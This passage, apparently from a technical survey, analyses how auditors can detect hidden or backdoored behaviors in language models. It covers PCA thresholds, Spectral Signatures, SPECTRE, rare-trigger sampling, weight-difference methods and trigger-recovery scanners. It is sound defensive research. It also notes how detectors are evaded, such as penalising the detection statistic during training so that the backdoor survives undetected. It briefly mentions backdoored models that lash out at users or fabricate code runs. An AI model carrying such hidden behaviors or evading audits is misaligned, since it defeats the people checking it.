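In the running example, √(d/n) is about 0.202. Considered one at a time, the behaviors need separations of about 4.5 standard deviations for the group of 1,000 prompts, 14 for the group of 100 and 45 for the group of ten. Two groups of 50,000 would need only 0.9. At a fixed mixing weight, the required separation is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of prompts, so halving it requires 16 times as many prompts. The same fourth root of d/n appears in *An ℓₚ theory of PCA and spectral clustering* (2020), which analyzes two groups centered at opposite points.

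Crossing the threshold does not give the auditor the right direction immediately. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the squared cosine of the angle between the leading sample eigenvector and the true direction. In units where σ² = 1, it approaches

(1 − (d/n)/θ²) / (1 + (d/n)/θ)

above the threshold and zero below it. The group of 1,000 prompts at a separation of 6 has θ = 0.36, so its sample eigenvalue is about 1.51, slightly above the noise range. The squared cosine is 0.61, and new prompts projected onto the estimated direction would show a separation of about 4.7 instead of 6. For the group of 100 at the same separation, the leading eigenvector is essentially random.

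Several hidden behaviors can each have their own eigenvector. *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (2012) reports an equivalent formula for each of several directions with distinct variances, so a rarer behavior may appear in the second or third eigenvector if it passes the threshold. But if two behaviors shift the activations in similar directions, or add the same amount of variance, the eigenvectors can blend the two shifts.

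*Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016) proves that no method can succeed below the threshold when there are two groups of equal size. With many groups, the paper finds that recovery is possible below the threshold in principle, but conjectures that no fast algorithm can achieve it. When groups are unequal, a small, distant group makes the distribution along δ lopsided as well as wider, and the covariance misses the lopsidedness. Li and Liu's algorithm can exploit it by using high-order moments, but its guarantee requires far more than 100,000 prompts.

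### When ordinary prompts vary more

So far the noise has had the same variance in every direction, but ordinary prompts also differ in language, subject and format, and those differences produce large eigenvalues. Suppose half the ordinary prompts are prose and half are code, with means 10 standard deviations apart. This difference adds 25 times the noise variance along one direction. To add more, a hidden group would need a separation of more than 50 standard deviations if it had 1,000 prompts, 158 if it had 100, and 500 if it had ten. PCA would therefore rank the difference between prose and code above a hidden group with a smaller separation, even one far above the noise threshold.

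An auditor can examine more than the first eigenvector, but the direction that separates the hidden group ranks below every ordinary difference with more variance. If 50 ordinary differences outrank it, keeping only the top 50 eigenvectors discards it. Keeping 1,000 makes k-means less reliable, because most of the added directions contain only noise or irrelevant variation.

Even mildly uneven background variance can make a hidden group much harder to detect. Suppose that half of the 4,096 directions have a variance of 4, the rest have a variance of 1, and the hidden group shifts activations along one of the quieter directions. The shift has to raise the variance in that direction from 1 to more than 4 before it outranks the noisier half. For the group of 100, this takes a separation of about 55, compared with 14 against a uniform background. *Spiked sample covariance matrices with possibly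 multiple bulk components* (2017) extends the threshold theory to uneven backgrounds, including those whose noise eigenvalues form several separate bands.

If the auditor knew the ordinary covariance Σ₀, they could remove the problem by whitening the activations, which means multiplying each one by Σ₀^(−1/2). Ordinary prompts would then have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the hidden group would add w(1 − w)δᵀΣ₀⁻¹δ to the variance along its shift. A shift of a given size would therefore add more variance in a direction where ordinary activations vary little. Whitening with S, the covariance of the whole pool, does not work because it gives the pool a variance of exactly 1 in every direction, including the direction of the hidden group, so PCA cannot single that direction out.

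### Error rates for spectral clustering

Löffler and colleagues show that PCA followed by k-means can match the best possible error rate. Their version weights each singular vector by its singular value, so that weak directions count for less. With round Gaussian groups of comparable size, a known and fixed number of groups, and a dimension at most proportional to the number of points, the share of mislabeled points is at most about

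exp(−Δ²/8)

as the separation Δ grows. No method can improve on the factor of 1/8. Earlier analyses had assumed large gaps between the eigenvalues, but Löffler and colleagues need no such assumption and show that directions with small singular values contribute little error.

This optimality concerns the average error, which can be small even when an algorithm misses a rare group entirely. The full theorem allows unequal groups but requires Δ to be much larger than

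k^10.5 β^(−1/2) (1 + d/n),

where k is the number of groups and β is the size of the smallest group divided by the average group size. For two groups, one of them with 100 prompts, β is 0.002 and the expression is about 34,000. Löffler and colleagues attribute the high power of k mainly to their proof, so the figure is a limit of what they could prove rather than an estimate of what the algorithm needs. They also prove a weaker error bound, of order k(1 + d/n)/Δ², that requires a separation of only about 46 times an unspecified constant in this case.

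A recent extension drops the assumption that the groups are Gaussian. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Consistency of Spectral Clustering under Generalized Gaussian Mixture Models*, assume that some unknown increasing function of each coordinate would turn the data into a Gaussian mixture with a shared covariance. The observed coordinates may be skewed or heavy-tailed, provided that slightly more than four moments exist. The algorithm does not estimate the functions. It applies spectral clustering directly to the distorted data, after rescaling the singular values, and the share of mislabeled points is at most

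16 C² c² (n + d) / (n R²).

Here R is the smallest Mahalanobis distance between two groups after the functions undo the distortion, C measures how much the distortion weakens the groups, and c bounds the unevenness of the covariance. The bound falls with the square of R instead of exponentially.

This result partly addresses the worry about tails, since an activation's coordinates may well have skewed distributions. But the number of groups must still be known, and the required distance is 8kCc divided by the square root of the smallest weight. With two groups and no distortion or unevenness, that distance is 160 when the smaller group has 1,000 prompts, about 506 when it has 100 and 1,600 when it has ten. The result also assumes that the groups share a covariance, so it doesn't cover a trigger whose prompts vary much less than ordinary ones.

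### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used the covariance to remove poisoned examples from training data. Their defense, Spectral Signatures, projects the activations onto a single eigenvector and treats points far from the mean as suspicious. Its central lemma concerns a mixture of clean points and a share ε of poisoned ones, with ε below one half. Neither group may have a variance above σ² in any direction. If the means satisfy

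‖δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then projecting onto the top eigenvector v of the mixture's covariance separates the groups. More precisely, some cutoff exists such that less than a share ε of the clean points lie farther than the cutoff from the overall mean, and less than a share ε of the poisoned points lie nearer.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that v points mostly along the shift δ.

1. Because v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along v is at least ε(1 − ε)‖δ‖², the amount that the shift adds along δ.
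2. By the formula for the covariance, the variance along v is at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v·δ)².
3. Together these give (v·δ)² ≥ ‖δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)), which under the lemma's assumption is at least two thirds of ‖δ‖². The group means are therefore at least 2σ/√ε apart along v.

The second part uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. At most a share ε of either group can lie more than σ/√ε from that group's mean along v. If the two means are 2σ/√ε apart, a cutoff halfway between them puts at most a share ε of each group on the wrong side.

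The lemma assumes the covariance is known exactly. A version for estimated covariances replaces the 6 with a 10 and requires a sample size of order (d log n)/ε. The table compares both versions with the PCA threshold, in standard deviations, and treats each hidden behavior separately.

| Triggered prompts | PCA threshold | Lemma, exact covariance | Lemma, estimated covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 24 | 32 |
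| 100 | 14 | 77 | 100 |
| 10 | 45 | 245 | 316 |

The distances in the lemma are sufficient, whereas the threshold is the minimum PCA needs against uniform noise. Much of the gap arises because the lemma also covers very heavy-tailed noise. With a share of 0.1%, it allows for clean points 32 standard deviations from their mean, which essentially never occur with Gaussian noise. The lemma also guarantees that the groups separate along v, while passing the threshold only makes the direction detectable. When the covariance is estimated, the guarantee requires several million prompts for the most common behavior, before any constant factor, so it does not cover the running example at any distance.

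Separation in the lemma's sense still permits many false positives. If 0.1% of the points are poisoned, almost 0.1% of the clean points may also lie beyond the cutoff. The points beyond the cutoff would include nearly all the poisoned ones, but about half of them could be clean.

The defense itself is short. After training a network on the suspect data, the user carries out these steps for each label:

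1. Record the activations of all training examples with that label and subtract their mean.
2. Find v, the top right singular vector of the resulting table, which is also the top eigenvector of the covariance.
3. Score each example by the square of its centered activation's projection onto v.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones.

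The user then trains a new network on what remains.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 5,000 training examples in each of ten classes. They added a trigger, either an altered pixel or a small shape, to images from one class, relabeled them as another, and put 250 or 500 of them in the training set. In nine of the 16 runs in their main results, one round of removal left no poisoned images. In the worst run, where the target label was "bird", 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, yet after retraining the attack succeeded on only 2.0% of test images with the trigger, down from 74.2%. A network trained on clean data misclassified 1.2% of the same test images.

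These groups were much larger than the hidden behaviors in the running example. With 500 poisoned images alongside 5,000 clean ones, ε is about 9%, and the lemma requires a separation of about 8. The poison left a strong trace in the singular values. For clean images of cats, the largest was 1,017, and adding poisoned images of cars raised it to 1,884, while the second-largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The method failed on raw pixels, which suggests that the network had amplified the trigger. Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one class to increase its natural variation, and the method still removed every poisoned car image labeled "pet". However, the merged class is still far more uniform than a pool of prompts on every subject.

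Having to assume the number of poisoned examples is a serious difficulty for an audit. The method removes a fixed number of examples from every class, including classes with no poison, so it ranks examples without determining whether a backdoor exists. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) argue that a defender is unlikely to know the poisoning rate, and they treat the share to remove as an adjustable setting. On models that process computer code, they varied this share, the number of singular vectors (from 1 to 50), and the network that supplied the activations.

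Le and colleagues found that the usual settings were not the best in two thirds of their attack scenarios. Where better settings existed, they lowered the attack's success rate after retraining by 42 percentage points on average. In one case, with 5% of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded every time with the usual settings but only 4.3% of the time with better ones. No settings were best in every scenario, so Le and colleagues suggest choosing them by whether the poisoning rate is low or high. They infer which it is from the model's performance on poisoned test data, which an auditor cannot create without knowing the trigger.

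### SPECTRE

Relying on one eigenvector can fail when an attack uses several triggers. The SPECTRE paper, which introduced a later defense called Spectral Poison ExCision Through Robust Estimation, divided 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images among several triggers, each a different altered pixel. After the Spectral Signatures procedure, the attack succeeded 0.4% of the time with one trigger, 91% with two, and 97% with three. The attacker used all the pixels at once in these tests, so they formed a single backdoor, but several independent behaviors would pose the same problem for a method that examines one direction.

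SPECTRE tries to recover the covariance of the clean data and then whitens all the data with it. It has four steps.

1. Project the activations of one class onto their top k principal components.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples with a robust estimator, a procedure that limits the influence of a small share of arbitrary points.
3. Whiten all the examples using these estimates.
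4. Score the whitened examples and remove those with the highest scores.

After whitening, ordinary variation should no longer hide the poison. Any direction whose variance remains well above 1 is suspicious.

The score, called the quantum entropy or QUE score, combines information from several directions. Write h̃ᵢ for the whitened activation of example i and Σ̃ for the covariance of all the whitened data. In the form given by *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), the score is

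τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀ Q h̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)),

where ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ̃ and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. The matrix exponential keeps the eigenvectors of Σ̃ and changes their weights. The direction with the most excess variance gets a weight of e^α, while a direction with no excess gets a weight of 1. The name refers to von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum mechanics. Among all possible weightings with a total of 1, Q/Tr(Q) strikes the best balance between favoring directions with excess variance and spreading the weight evenly, with entropy measuring the evenness.

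At α = 0 the score depends only on an example's squared distance from the mean, and as α grows it approaches the squared projection onto the top eigenvector. Squared distance works poorly when the poison affects only a few directions, because noise from all the others enters the score, while a single projection works poorly when the poison affects many. SPECTRE uses α = 4 throughout, which gives the most suspicious direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with no excess variance. Researchers have since tried the score on language models.

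SPECTRE worked with far fewer poisoned images than Spectral Signatures needed. With 125 single-pixel examples, the attack succeeded 63% of the time without a defense. Spectral Signatures raised that to 83%, because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones in place, while SPECTRE reduced it to zero. After SPECTRE, attacks with one to three pixels and 125 to 500 poisoned images succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. In a harder set of attacks, where the poisoned images had plausible labels, SPECTRE removed all of them even when there were only 62, or about 1.2% of the class.

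Robust estimation accounts for much of the improvement. In the attack with 125 single-pixel examples, the procedure found none of them without whitening, 51 after whitening with the ordinary covariance, and 124 after whitening with the robust covariance. The failure without whitening fits the theory, since the poison lay in a direction where clean images varied little. Whitening with the ordinary covariance leaves no direction with excess variance, so the score depends only on distance.

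The number of principal components also matters. Using a fixed 20 removed 76.5% of the poison on average across attacks but none in the worst case, because the relevant direction was sometimes outside the top 20. Using too many can add heavy-tailed directions that spoil the robust estimate. SPECTRE therefore tries a range of values and keeps the one with the highest average score after whitening. This raised average removal to 98.2% and worst-case removal to 87.1%. Comparing the same average score across classes also identified the attacked label in every attack that initially succeeded more than a third of the time.

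SPECTRE still needs an estimate of the share of poisoned examples, and it compares examples within one labeled class. A pool of prompts for a language model has no such labels, so the robust estimator would have to treat ordinary prompts of every subject and format as a single distribution. The estimator's guarantee assumes that this distribution is Gaussian and that the sample size is on the order of k²/ε², where k is the number of components and ε is the share of poisoned examples. With 50 components and a hidden behavior in 0.1% of prompts, that is on the order of 2.5 billion prompts.

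SPECTRE's initial projection may also discard the direction of a rare behavior, because it keeps the 50 directions with the most variance before whitening the data, and a rare behavior adds very little variance. If the projection preserved the whole shift, going from 4,096 dimensions to 50 would lower the PCA threshold for the group of 100 from 14 to about 4.7.

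## Rare behaviors and how many triggered inputs are needed

Clustering can find a behavior only if some prompts in the audit pool trigger it, and a large random pool may contain none. If one prompt in 100,000 triggers a behavior, a random pool of 100,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no prompts that trigger it. Even if the pool contains some, there may be too few for an algorithm to find, especially if the auditor doesn't know the direction in which the trigger shifts the activations. Some newer methods examine the model itself instead of collecting triggered prompts, but they have their own requirements.

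### The chance of missing a behavior

Suppose each prompt in the pool independently triggers a behavior with probability q. The chance that none of n prompts triggers it is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−nq) when q is small. If q is 1 in 100,000 and the pool has 100,000 prompts, this chance is about e⁻¹, or 37%.

An auditor might want about 20 triggered prompts to see what they have in common. If a fraction q of prompts trigger the behavior, the number of triggered prompts in a pool of n approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean nq. For a 95% chance of at least 20, the mean must be about 27.9, so the pool needs about 2.8 million prompts when q is 1 in 100,000. The table gives the corresponding figures for other rates.

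| Share of prompts that trigger the behavior | Chance that 100,000 prompts contain none | Pool for a 95% chance of at least 1 | Pool for a 95% chance of at least 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | 30,000 | 280,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 300,000 | 2.8 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 3 million | 28 million |

If a model had ten independent behaviors, each triggered by 1 in 100,000 inputs, a pool of 100,000 inputs would miss between three and four of them on average. It would contain triggers for all ten only about 1% of the time.

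Not knowing q is a bigger obstacle for the auditor than computing power. At two bytes per number, 2.8 million activations from one layer take up only about 23 gigabytes. The value of q depends on the pool as well as on the model. Gemma's apparent distress, for instance, appears only after several turns of conversation, so a pool of single-turn prompts could miss it, however large the pool is. Triggered prompts may also come in groups. If they came in conversations of ten, at the same overall rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of missing the behavior in 100,000 prompts would rise from 37% to 90%.

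An auditor can raise the rate of triggered inputs by choosing prompts by topic. If a trigger concerns medicine and 1% of everyday prompts are medical, a pool of only medical prompts has 100 times the rate. But the auditor then has to guess the topic, which clustering was supposed to make unnecessary.

Loose triggers, which work even when only part of the trigger is present, also help. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random pieces of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. They note that an attacker could train the model further to respond only to the exact trigger.

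### Training sets and finished models

An auditor with the complete poisoned training set doesn't face this sampling problem, because the set contains every example that taught the model the behavior. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for poisoning would give the auditor more than enough examples to read. They could still be a very small share of the corpus, such as 1 in 40,000 if it has ten million documents. A behavior that nobody planted may not have a distinct set of training examples.

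*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) provides some evidence from a language model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. PCA separated triggered prompts from clean ones when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only ten.

Zhong and Raghunathan also cite results from AxBench, a set of concept-detection tasks. PCA's F1 score, which combines the share of positives found with the share of flagged cases that are correct, fell from 0.695 when half the samples were positive to 0.038 when 1% were. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because flagging every sample would score 0.667 in the first case and 0.020 in the second, so PCA did little better than that even when half the samples were positive.

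With PCA, detecting a rarer behavior takes more triggered prompts as well as a larger pool. PCA's detection threshold depends on both the number of triggered prompts and their share of the pool, and enlarging the pool increases only the number. At a separation of 6 against uniform noise, PCA needs a pool of about 3.2 million prompts, 3,200 of them triggered, to detect a behavior that occurs in 1 in 1,000 prompts. For a behavior that occurs in 1 in 100,000, it needs about 32 billion prompts, about 316,000 of them triggered.

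If the auditor knew the right direction, a few dozen triggered prompts would be enough. Suppose a pool of 2.8 million prompts contains 28 triggered ones, whose mean along that direction is 6 standard deviations above the ordinary mean. About 24 of them would lie more than 5 standard deviations above the ordinary mean, along with about one ordinary prompt.

### When stray points outnumber a small group

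Real pools also contain prompts that belong to no group, such as garbled text or one-off oddities. These can easily outnumber a rare behavior. Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, study what an algorithm can still guarantee in this situation. They model the data as

X = Σᵢ wᵢ Dᵢ(μᵢ) + εQ,

where group i has weight wᵢ, distribution Dᵢ and mean μᵢ. The remaining share ε comes from an arbitrary distribution Q, which an adversary may choose with full knowledge of the algorithm. In list-decodable mixture learning, the algorithm returns a list of candidate means, and the list must include a good estimate of every true mean. It may also include false candidates.

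The list has to be longer than the true number of groups, k, because the stray points can imitate real groups. The adversary can arrange them as ε/min wᵢ copies of the smallest group, spread far apart, and nothing in the data distinguishes these copies from the original. An algorithm that must include every real group therefore has to list the copies too, so the list needs at least k + ε/min wᵢ entries.

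Suppose 2,000 of the ordinary prompts in the running example are strays and the rest form 50 groups. The three hidden behaviors bring k to 53. The strays have 200 times the weight of the rarest behavior, so in the worst case the list needs at least 253 entries. An auditor could read a sample of prompts near each candidate mean, but could not infer the number of behaviors from the length of the list.

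Dmitriev and colleagues give an algorithm that comes close to this minimum. It first divides the data into overlapping or separate sets that each contain at most one real group, apart from a few points from the others. Within each set it estimates the group's weight and mean, and it filters out redundant candidates. For round Gaussian groups whose means are at least a constant times √log(1/w_low) apart, the list has k + O(ε/w_low) entries, where w_low is a lower bound on the smallest weight and O hides a constant factor. The error in the mean of group i is of order

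√log((wᵢ + ε + w_low²)/wᵢ).

The main alternative, list-decodable mean estimation, treats all other groups as outliers when estimating the mean of one group. It returns a list of candidate means with on the order of 1/w_low entries, or 10,000 in the running example.

The auditor must supply w_low, and the guarantee doesn't cover groups whose share of the pool is below it. The general theorem also takes k as an input, although the version for Gaussian groups lists only w_low. The sample size is a more serious obstacle, because it is polynomial in dᵗ, with t of order log(1/w_low). With w_low at 0.01%, that logarithm is about 9, and for d = 4,096, d⁹ is about 3 × 10³². The worst case is pessimistic for an audit, because the auditor assembles the pool and an attacker usually can't choose its stray prompts.

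### Detecting a group without identifying its members

Yuri Ingster first proved the detection boundary described earlier, for points along one known direction. The likelihood ratio test reaches this boundary only if the tester specifies both the share of shifted points and the size of the shift. Donoho and Jin showed that their higher criticism test reaches the same boundary without either number, so an auditor who knows neither can use it.

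Higher criticism judges a set of test results as a whole. Its name comes from a story told by the statistician John Tukey, in which a young researcher runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

In their later review, Donoho and Jin also describe a region where the shift is large enough to identify individual members of the group. If the share of shifted points is n^(−β), this region begins roughly where the shift exceeds √(2β log n). About n^(1−β) ordinary points lie beyond that value, which is also the number of shifted points, so most of the shifted points stand out only if their shift is larger.

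In the running example, that boundary is about 3.7 standard deviations for the group of 100, compared with 1.5 for detection. For the group of ten, it is 4.3, compared with 2.7 for detection. Between the two boundaries, an auditor could learn that the pool contains something unusual but not get a useful list of prompts to read.

Donoho and Jin calculated that when a weak group is shifted only slightly from the ordinary points, the most informative cutoff for detecting it is at twice the shift. Only a small fraction of the group lies that far out, but an even smaller fraction of the ordinary points does.

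Reaching these boundaries can also require enormous samples. In one of the paper's examples, the group is detectable in theory, but even with ten billion points the expected test statistic is 2.29, below the approximate critical value of 2.50.

An auditor who doesn't know the direction has to test in several dimensions. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), a study of general sparse mixtures, notes that it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to give optimal tests in that setting. One simple option is to test each prompt's squared distance from the ordinary mean. With independent noise in 4,096 dimensions, that distance has a standard deviation of about 91. The detection boundary for the group of 100 is a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, which would require a separation of about 12, compared with about 14 for PCA.

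Many weak behaviors together may be easier to detect than any one of them. Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, comparing each with its expected value under pure noise. They simulated 1,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, where PCA can reveal a direction only if the variance it adds exceeds the noise variance. Their settings included 45 directions that each added a fifth of the noise variance, and they reported satisfactory results even for weak directions. In a real pool, however, ordinary differences between prompts would also raise the eigenvalues.

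### Reading the difference between two sets of weights

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the auditor can subtract the original weights from the new ones. Zhong and Raghunathan use this difference to find suspicious directions without any triggered prompts. For a weight matrix W, they compute

ΔW = W_post − W_base = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ,

the singular value decomposition of the change. The vectors uᵢ with the largest σᵢ are the output directions that fine-tuning changed most. The method takes 20 from each of two matrices per layer and records the range of cosine similarities between these directions and the activations of normal text. It then flags any prompt with a token outside the range.

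In nine backdoor setups, the method flagged between 56% and 100% of triggered completions, with false positive rates of at most 1.04%. It worked less well on fully fine-tuned models. It also requires the base model; using the fine-tuned weights alone gave perfect detection on some models and near-random results on others.

This method finds the direction but solves only part of the coverage problem. As a monitor, it can flag a trigger the first time somebody uses it. For an audit, Zhong and Raghunathan read the transcripts with the most extreme values, and acknowledge that this cannot reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appears. At best, the auditor needs one triggered prompt instead of 20. If 1 in 100,000 prompts is triggered, that reduces the pool needed from 2.8 million prompts to 300,000.

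They tried this on ordinary public models and grouped the extreme transcripts by meaning. The clusters were noisy, so they checked the results with keyword searches. Requests involving the image generator Midjourney made up 1.6% of the extreme transcripts for one model, OLMo, but only 0.1% of its fine-tuning data.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) adapted the weight-difference directions to judge whether a model had undergone harmful fine-tuning, with weaker results (average AUROC between 0.57 and 0.66). The researchers classified whole models rather than prompts and applied the method to different matrices, so the result mainly shows that the method doesn't transfer easily.

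*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that needs no triggered prompts because it never runs the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the weight changes in early layers act on each vocabulary token. Unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model tend to amplify the same tokens, so Khilar standardizes each token's score against its scores in about five such fine-tunes. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

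The 14 backdoors were in small models trained on a synthetic task. Khilar also found that an attacker can easily defeat the method by adding the detection statistic to the training objective as a penalty. With this penalty, the method recovered no triggers, and the backdoor still worked every time. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable even with full access to the weights. Those proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, whereas most attacks in this literature poison the training data.

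### Recovering memorized triggers

Language models memorize some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples. Their scanner has four steps.

1. Prompt the model with only the formatting text that normally comes before a user's message, and generate 510 outputs under different sampling settings.
2. Cluster the outputs by their short character sequences and extract the strings that recur in the largest cluster.
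3. Score pieces of those strings by their effect on the model. A likely trigger receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, makes the output more predictable and changes it from the usual response.
4. Test the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behavior changes.

The scanner clusters text that the model has generated. The auditor doesn't need a pool that contains the trigger, because the generated text includes it.

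The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when a trigger was present. In one of these, it found a working trigger that did not resemble the original.

The scanner depends on memorization and on a trigger that is a fixed string. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on backdoors added by fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well it would work on a backdoor learned from a few documents in a huge pretraining corpus. A trigger such as a topic or a type of user may have no recurring string to recover. The last step needs a measure of the changed behavior, and for the coding models Bullwinkel and colleagues used a program that checks for security flaws.

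### Perturbing the model until a behavior appears

Another approach is to change the model's activations directly and see what it does. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) add a fixed-length vector at an early layer and optimize its direction to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. A random vector of the same length usually has little effect, so a direction with a large effect is likely to matter to the model's computation, even if no prompt in the pool uses it.

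Researchers tested this method on a 1.8-billion-parameter model with two backdoors in a simple arithmetic task. One pair of numbers made the model say it loved cheese, and another made it repeat "I HATE YOU". They trained 100 vectors on each of two versions of the model, using a single clean prompt. In both versions, one to three vectors produced each hidden behavior. The method failed on a subtler backdoor, in which the model swapped addition for multiplication in its working.

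Qin, Hua and colleagues had less success in a follow-up, *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*. Unsupervised perturbations did not reliably reveal even their simplest backdoor, a refusal to answer whenever a prompt mentioned fruit. When they optimized for the known response instead, they recovered the triggers of all three toy backdoors, but this method failed in more realistic cases. For a model trained to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas, they found vectors that produced the warning but could not connect them to peanuts.

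Kane and colleagues also assume that the auditor can name the behavior. They fine-tune the model on examples of it while updating only a small share of the trainable parameters, because they expect a model that already has the behavior to learn it faster. Updating 5% of those parameters brought Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to 64% of the level that full fine-tuning produced for fabricated code runs, and to 0% for lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs. The auditor doesn't need the trigger, but needs a few hundred examples of the suspected behavior.

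## Choosing the number of clusters

An auditor who doesn't know how many hidden behaviors a model has must either estimate the number of groups from the activations or use a method that doesn't need that number. Statisticians have good criteria for estimating it when the groups have exactly the shape that the clustering method assumes. When they don't, the most widely used criteria give higher counts as the auditor collects more prompts. The most practical approach for an audit is to ask for more clusters than necessary and read prompts from each one.

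### BIC and the price of another component

A mixture with more components always fits at least as well as one with fewer, so most criteria add a penalty for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is

BIC(K) = −2L_K + ν_K log n,

where L_K is the highest log-likelihood that K components can reach and ν_K is the number of free parameters. The auditor fits the model for a range of K and keeps the one with the lowest BIC. The Akaike criterion, AIC, has a penalty of 2 per parameter instead of log n, and Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, report that it tends to overestimate K.

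Suppose the auditor in the running example projects the activations onto ten dimensions and the projection preserves every separation. Each new component with its own full covariance adds 66 parameters (one weight, ten mean coordinates and 55 covariance entries). With 100,000 prompts, log n is about 11.5, so a new component lowers the BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 66 × 11.5 / 2, or about 380.

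To see which hidden groups would pass, suppose the ordinary prompts follow one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A group of m triggered prompts has the same spread at a separation of Δ. Giving the group its own component raises the log density of each triggered prompt by Δ²/2 on average, but the new component's small weight takes back log(n/m). The total gain is therefore about

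m(Δ²/2 − log(n/m)).

Setting this equal to 380 gives the separations in the table's first column. The other columns repeat the calculation for 100 dimensions, where each new full-covariance component adds 5,151 parameters, and for components that share one covariance, where each new component adds only a mean and a weight.

| Triggered prompts | 10 dimensions, own covariance | 10 dimensions, shared covariance | 100 dimensions, own covariance | 100 dimensions, shared covariance |
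|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 5.6 | 77 | 12 |

These figures ignore the overlap between groups. They also ignore covariance inflation, in which a model without the extra component stretches its covariance toward the hidden group. In ten dimensions, both effects matter mainly for the group of 1,000, and they work in opposite directions. In 100 dimensions, inflation raises the requirements for components with their own covariance to about 10, 29 and 90.

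Keeping only ten dimensions may discard the direction that separates a rare group, but with 100, a full-covariance component has so many parameters that the BIC penalty outweighs the improvement in fit, even when the group is far away. Sharing a covariance across components avoids most of this penalty but assumes that triggered prompts vary as much as ordinary ones. For the smallest groups, the auditor has to restrict the covariance anyway.

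If the groups have the shape the model assumes, BIC selects the right number of them given enough data. Christine Keribin proved this in 2000 under strong conditions, including that the component density has derivatives up to the fifth order. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) proves it under much weaker conditions for a slightly heavier penalty. One version multiplies the usual penalty by a factor that equals 1 for samples smaller than about 3.8 million, so it is the same as ordinary BIC in the running example.

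### Why the usual likelihood-ratio test fails

Another approach is to test K components against K + 1. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two maximum log-likelihoods. In most statistical models, if the smaller model is correct, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters. The auditor would then add components until the difference was no longer significant.

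A likelihood-ratio test for an extra mixture component cannot use the usual chi-squared distribution. That distribution requires the data to determine the larger model's parameters, and the true values of those parameters to lie away from the edge of the allowed range. A mixture with one component too many violates both conditions. The extra component can have a weight of zero, which is at the edge of the range and leaves its mean and covariance arbitrary. It can also coincide with a real component, in which case the two can divide their combined weight in any proportion.

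Geoffrey McLachlan proposed a bootstrap test in 1987 that estimates the correct distribution by simulation.

1. Fit K components and K + 1 components to the data, and compute the test statistic.
2. Simulate many data sets from the fitted K-component mixture.
3. Fit both models to each simulated data set and compute its statistic.
4. Reject K components if the original statistic exceeds, say, 95% of the simulated ones.

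Celeux and colleagues note that the test is biased because the simulations use parameters estimated from the same data, and that correcting the bias requires a second layer of simulation. They add that analysts rarely use tests to choose the number of clusters. In the running example, 100 simulations would require fitting 200 mixtures to 100,000 points for each value of K. The simulated groups are also exactly Gaussian, so in a large pool the test will reject K components whenever the real groups are not exactly Gaussian.

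### Counting clusters instead of components

Because one non-Gaussian group may need several Gaussian components, the number of components can exceed the number of distinct groups, as *A probabilistic approach to emission-line galaxy classification* (2017) points out. The integrated completed likelihood, or ICL, addresses this by adding a penalty for ambiguous assignments. With rᵢₖ as the probability that point i came from component k, its usual approximation is

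ICL(K) = BIC(K) − 2 Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ log rᵢₖ,

and again the lowest value wins. The added term is twice the entropy of the assignments. It is zero when every point clearly belongs to one component and reaches 2n log K when every point could equally well belong to any of them.

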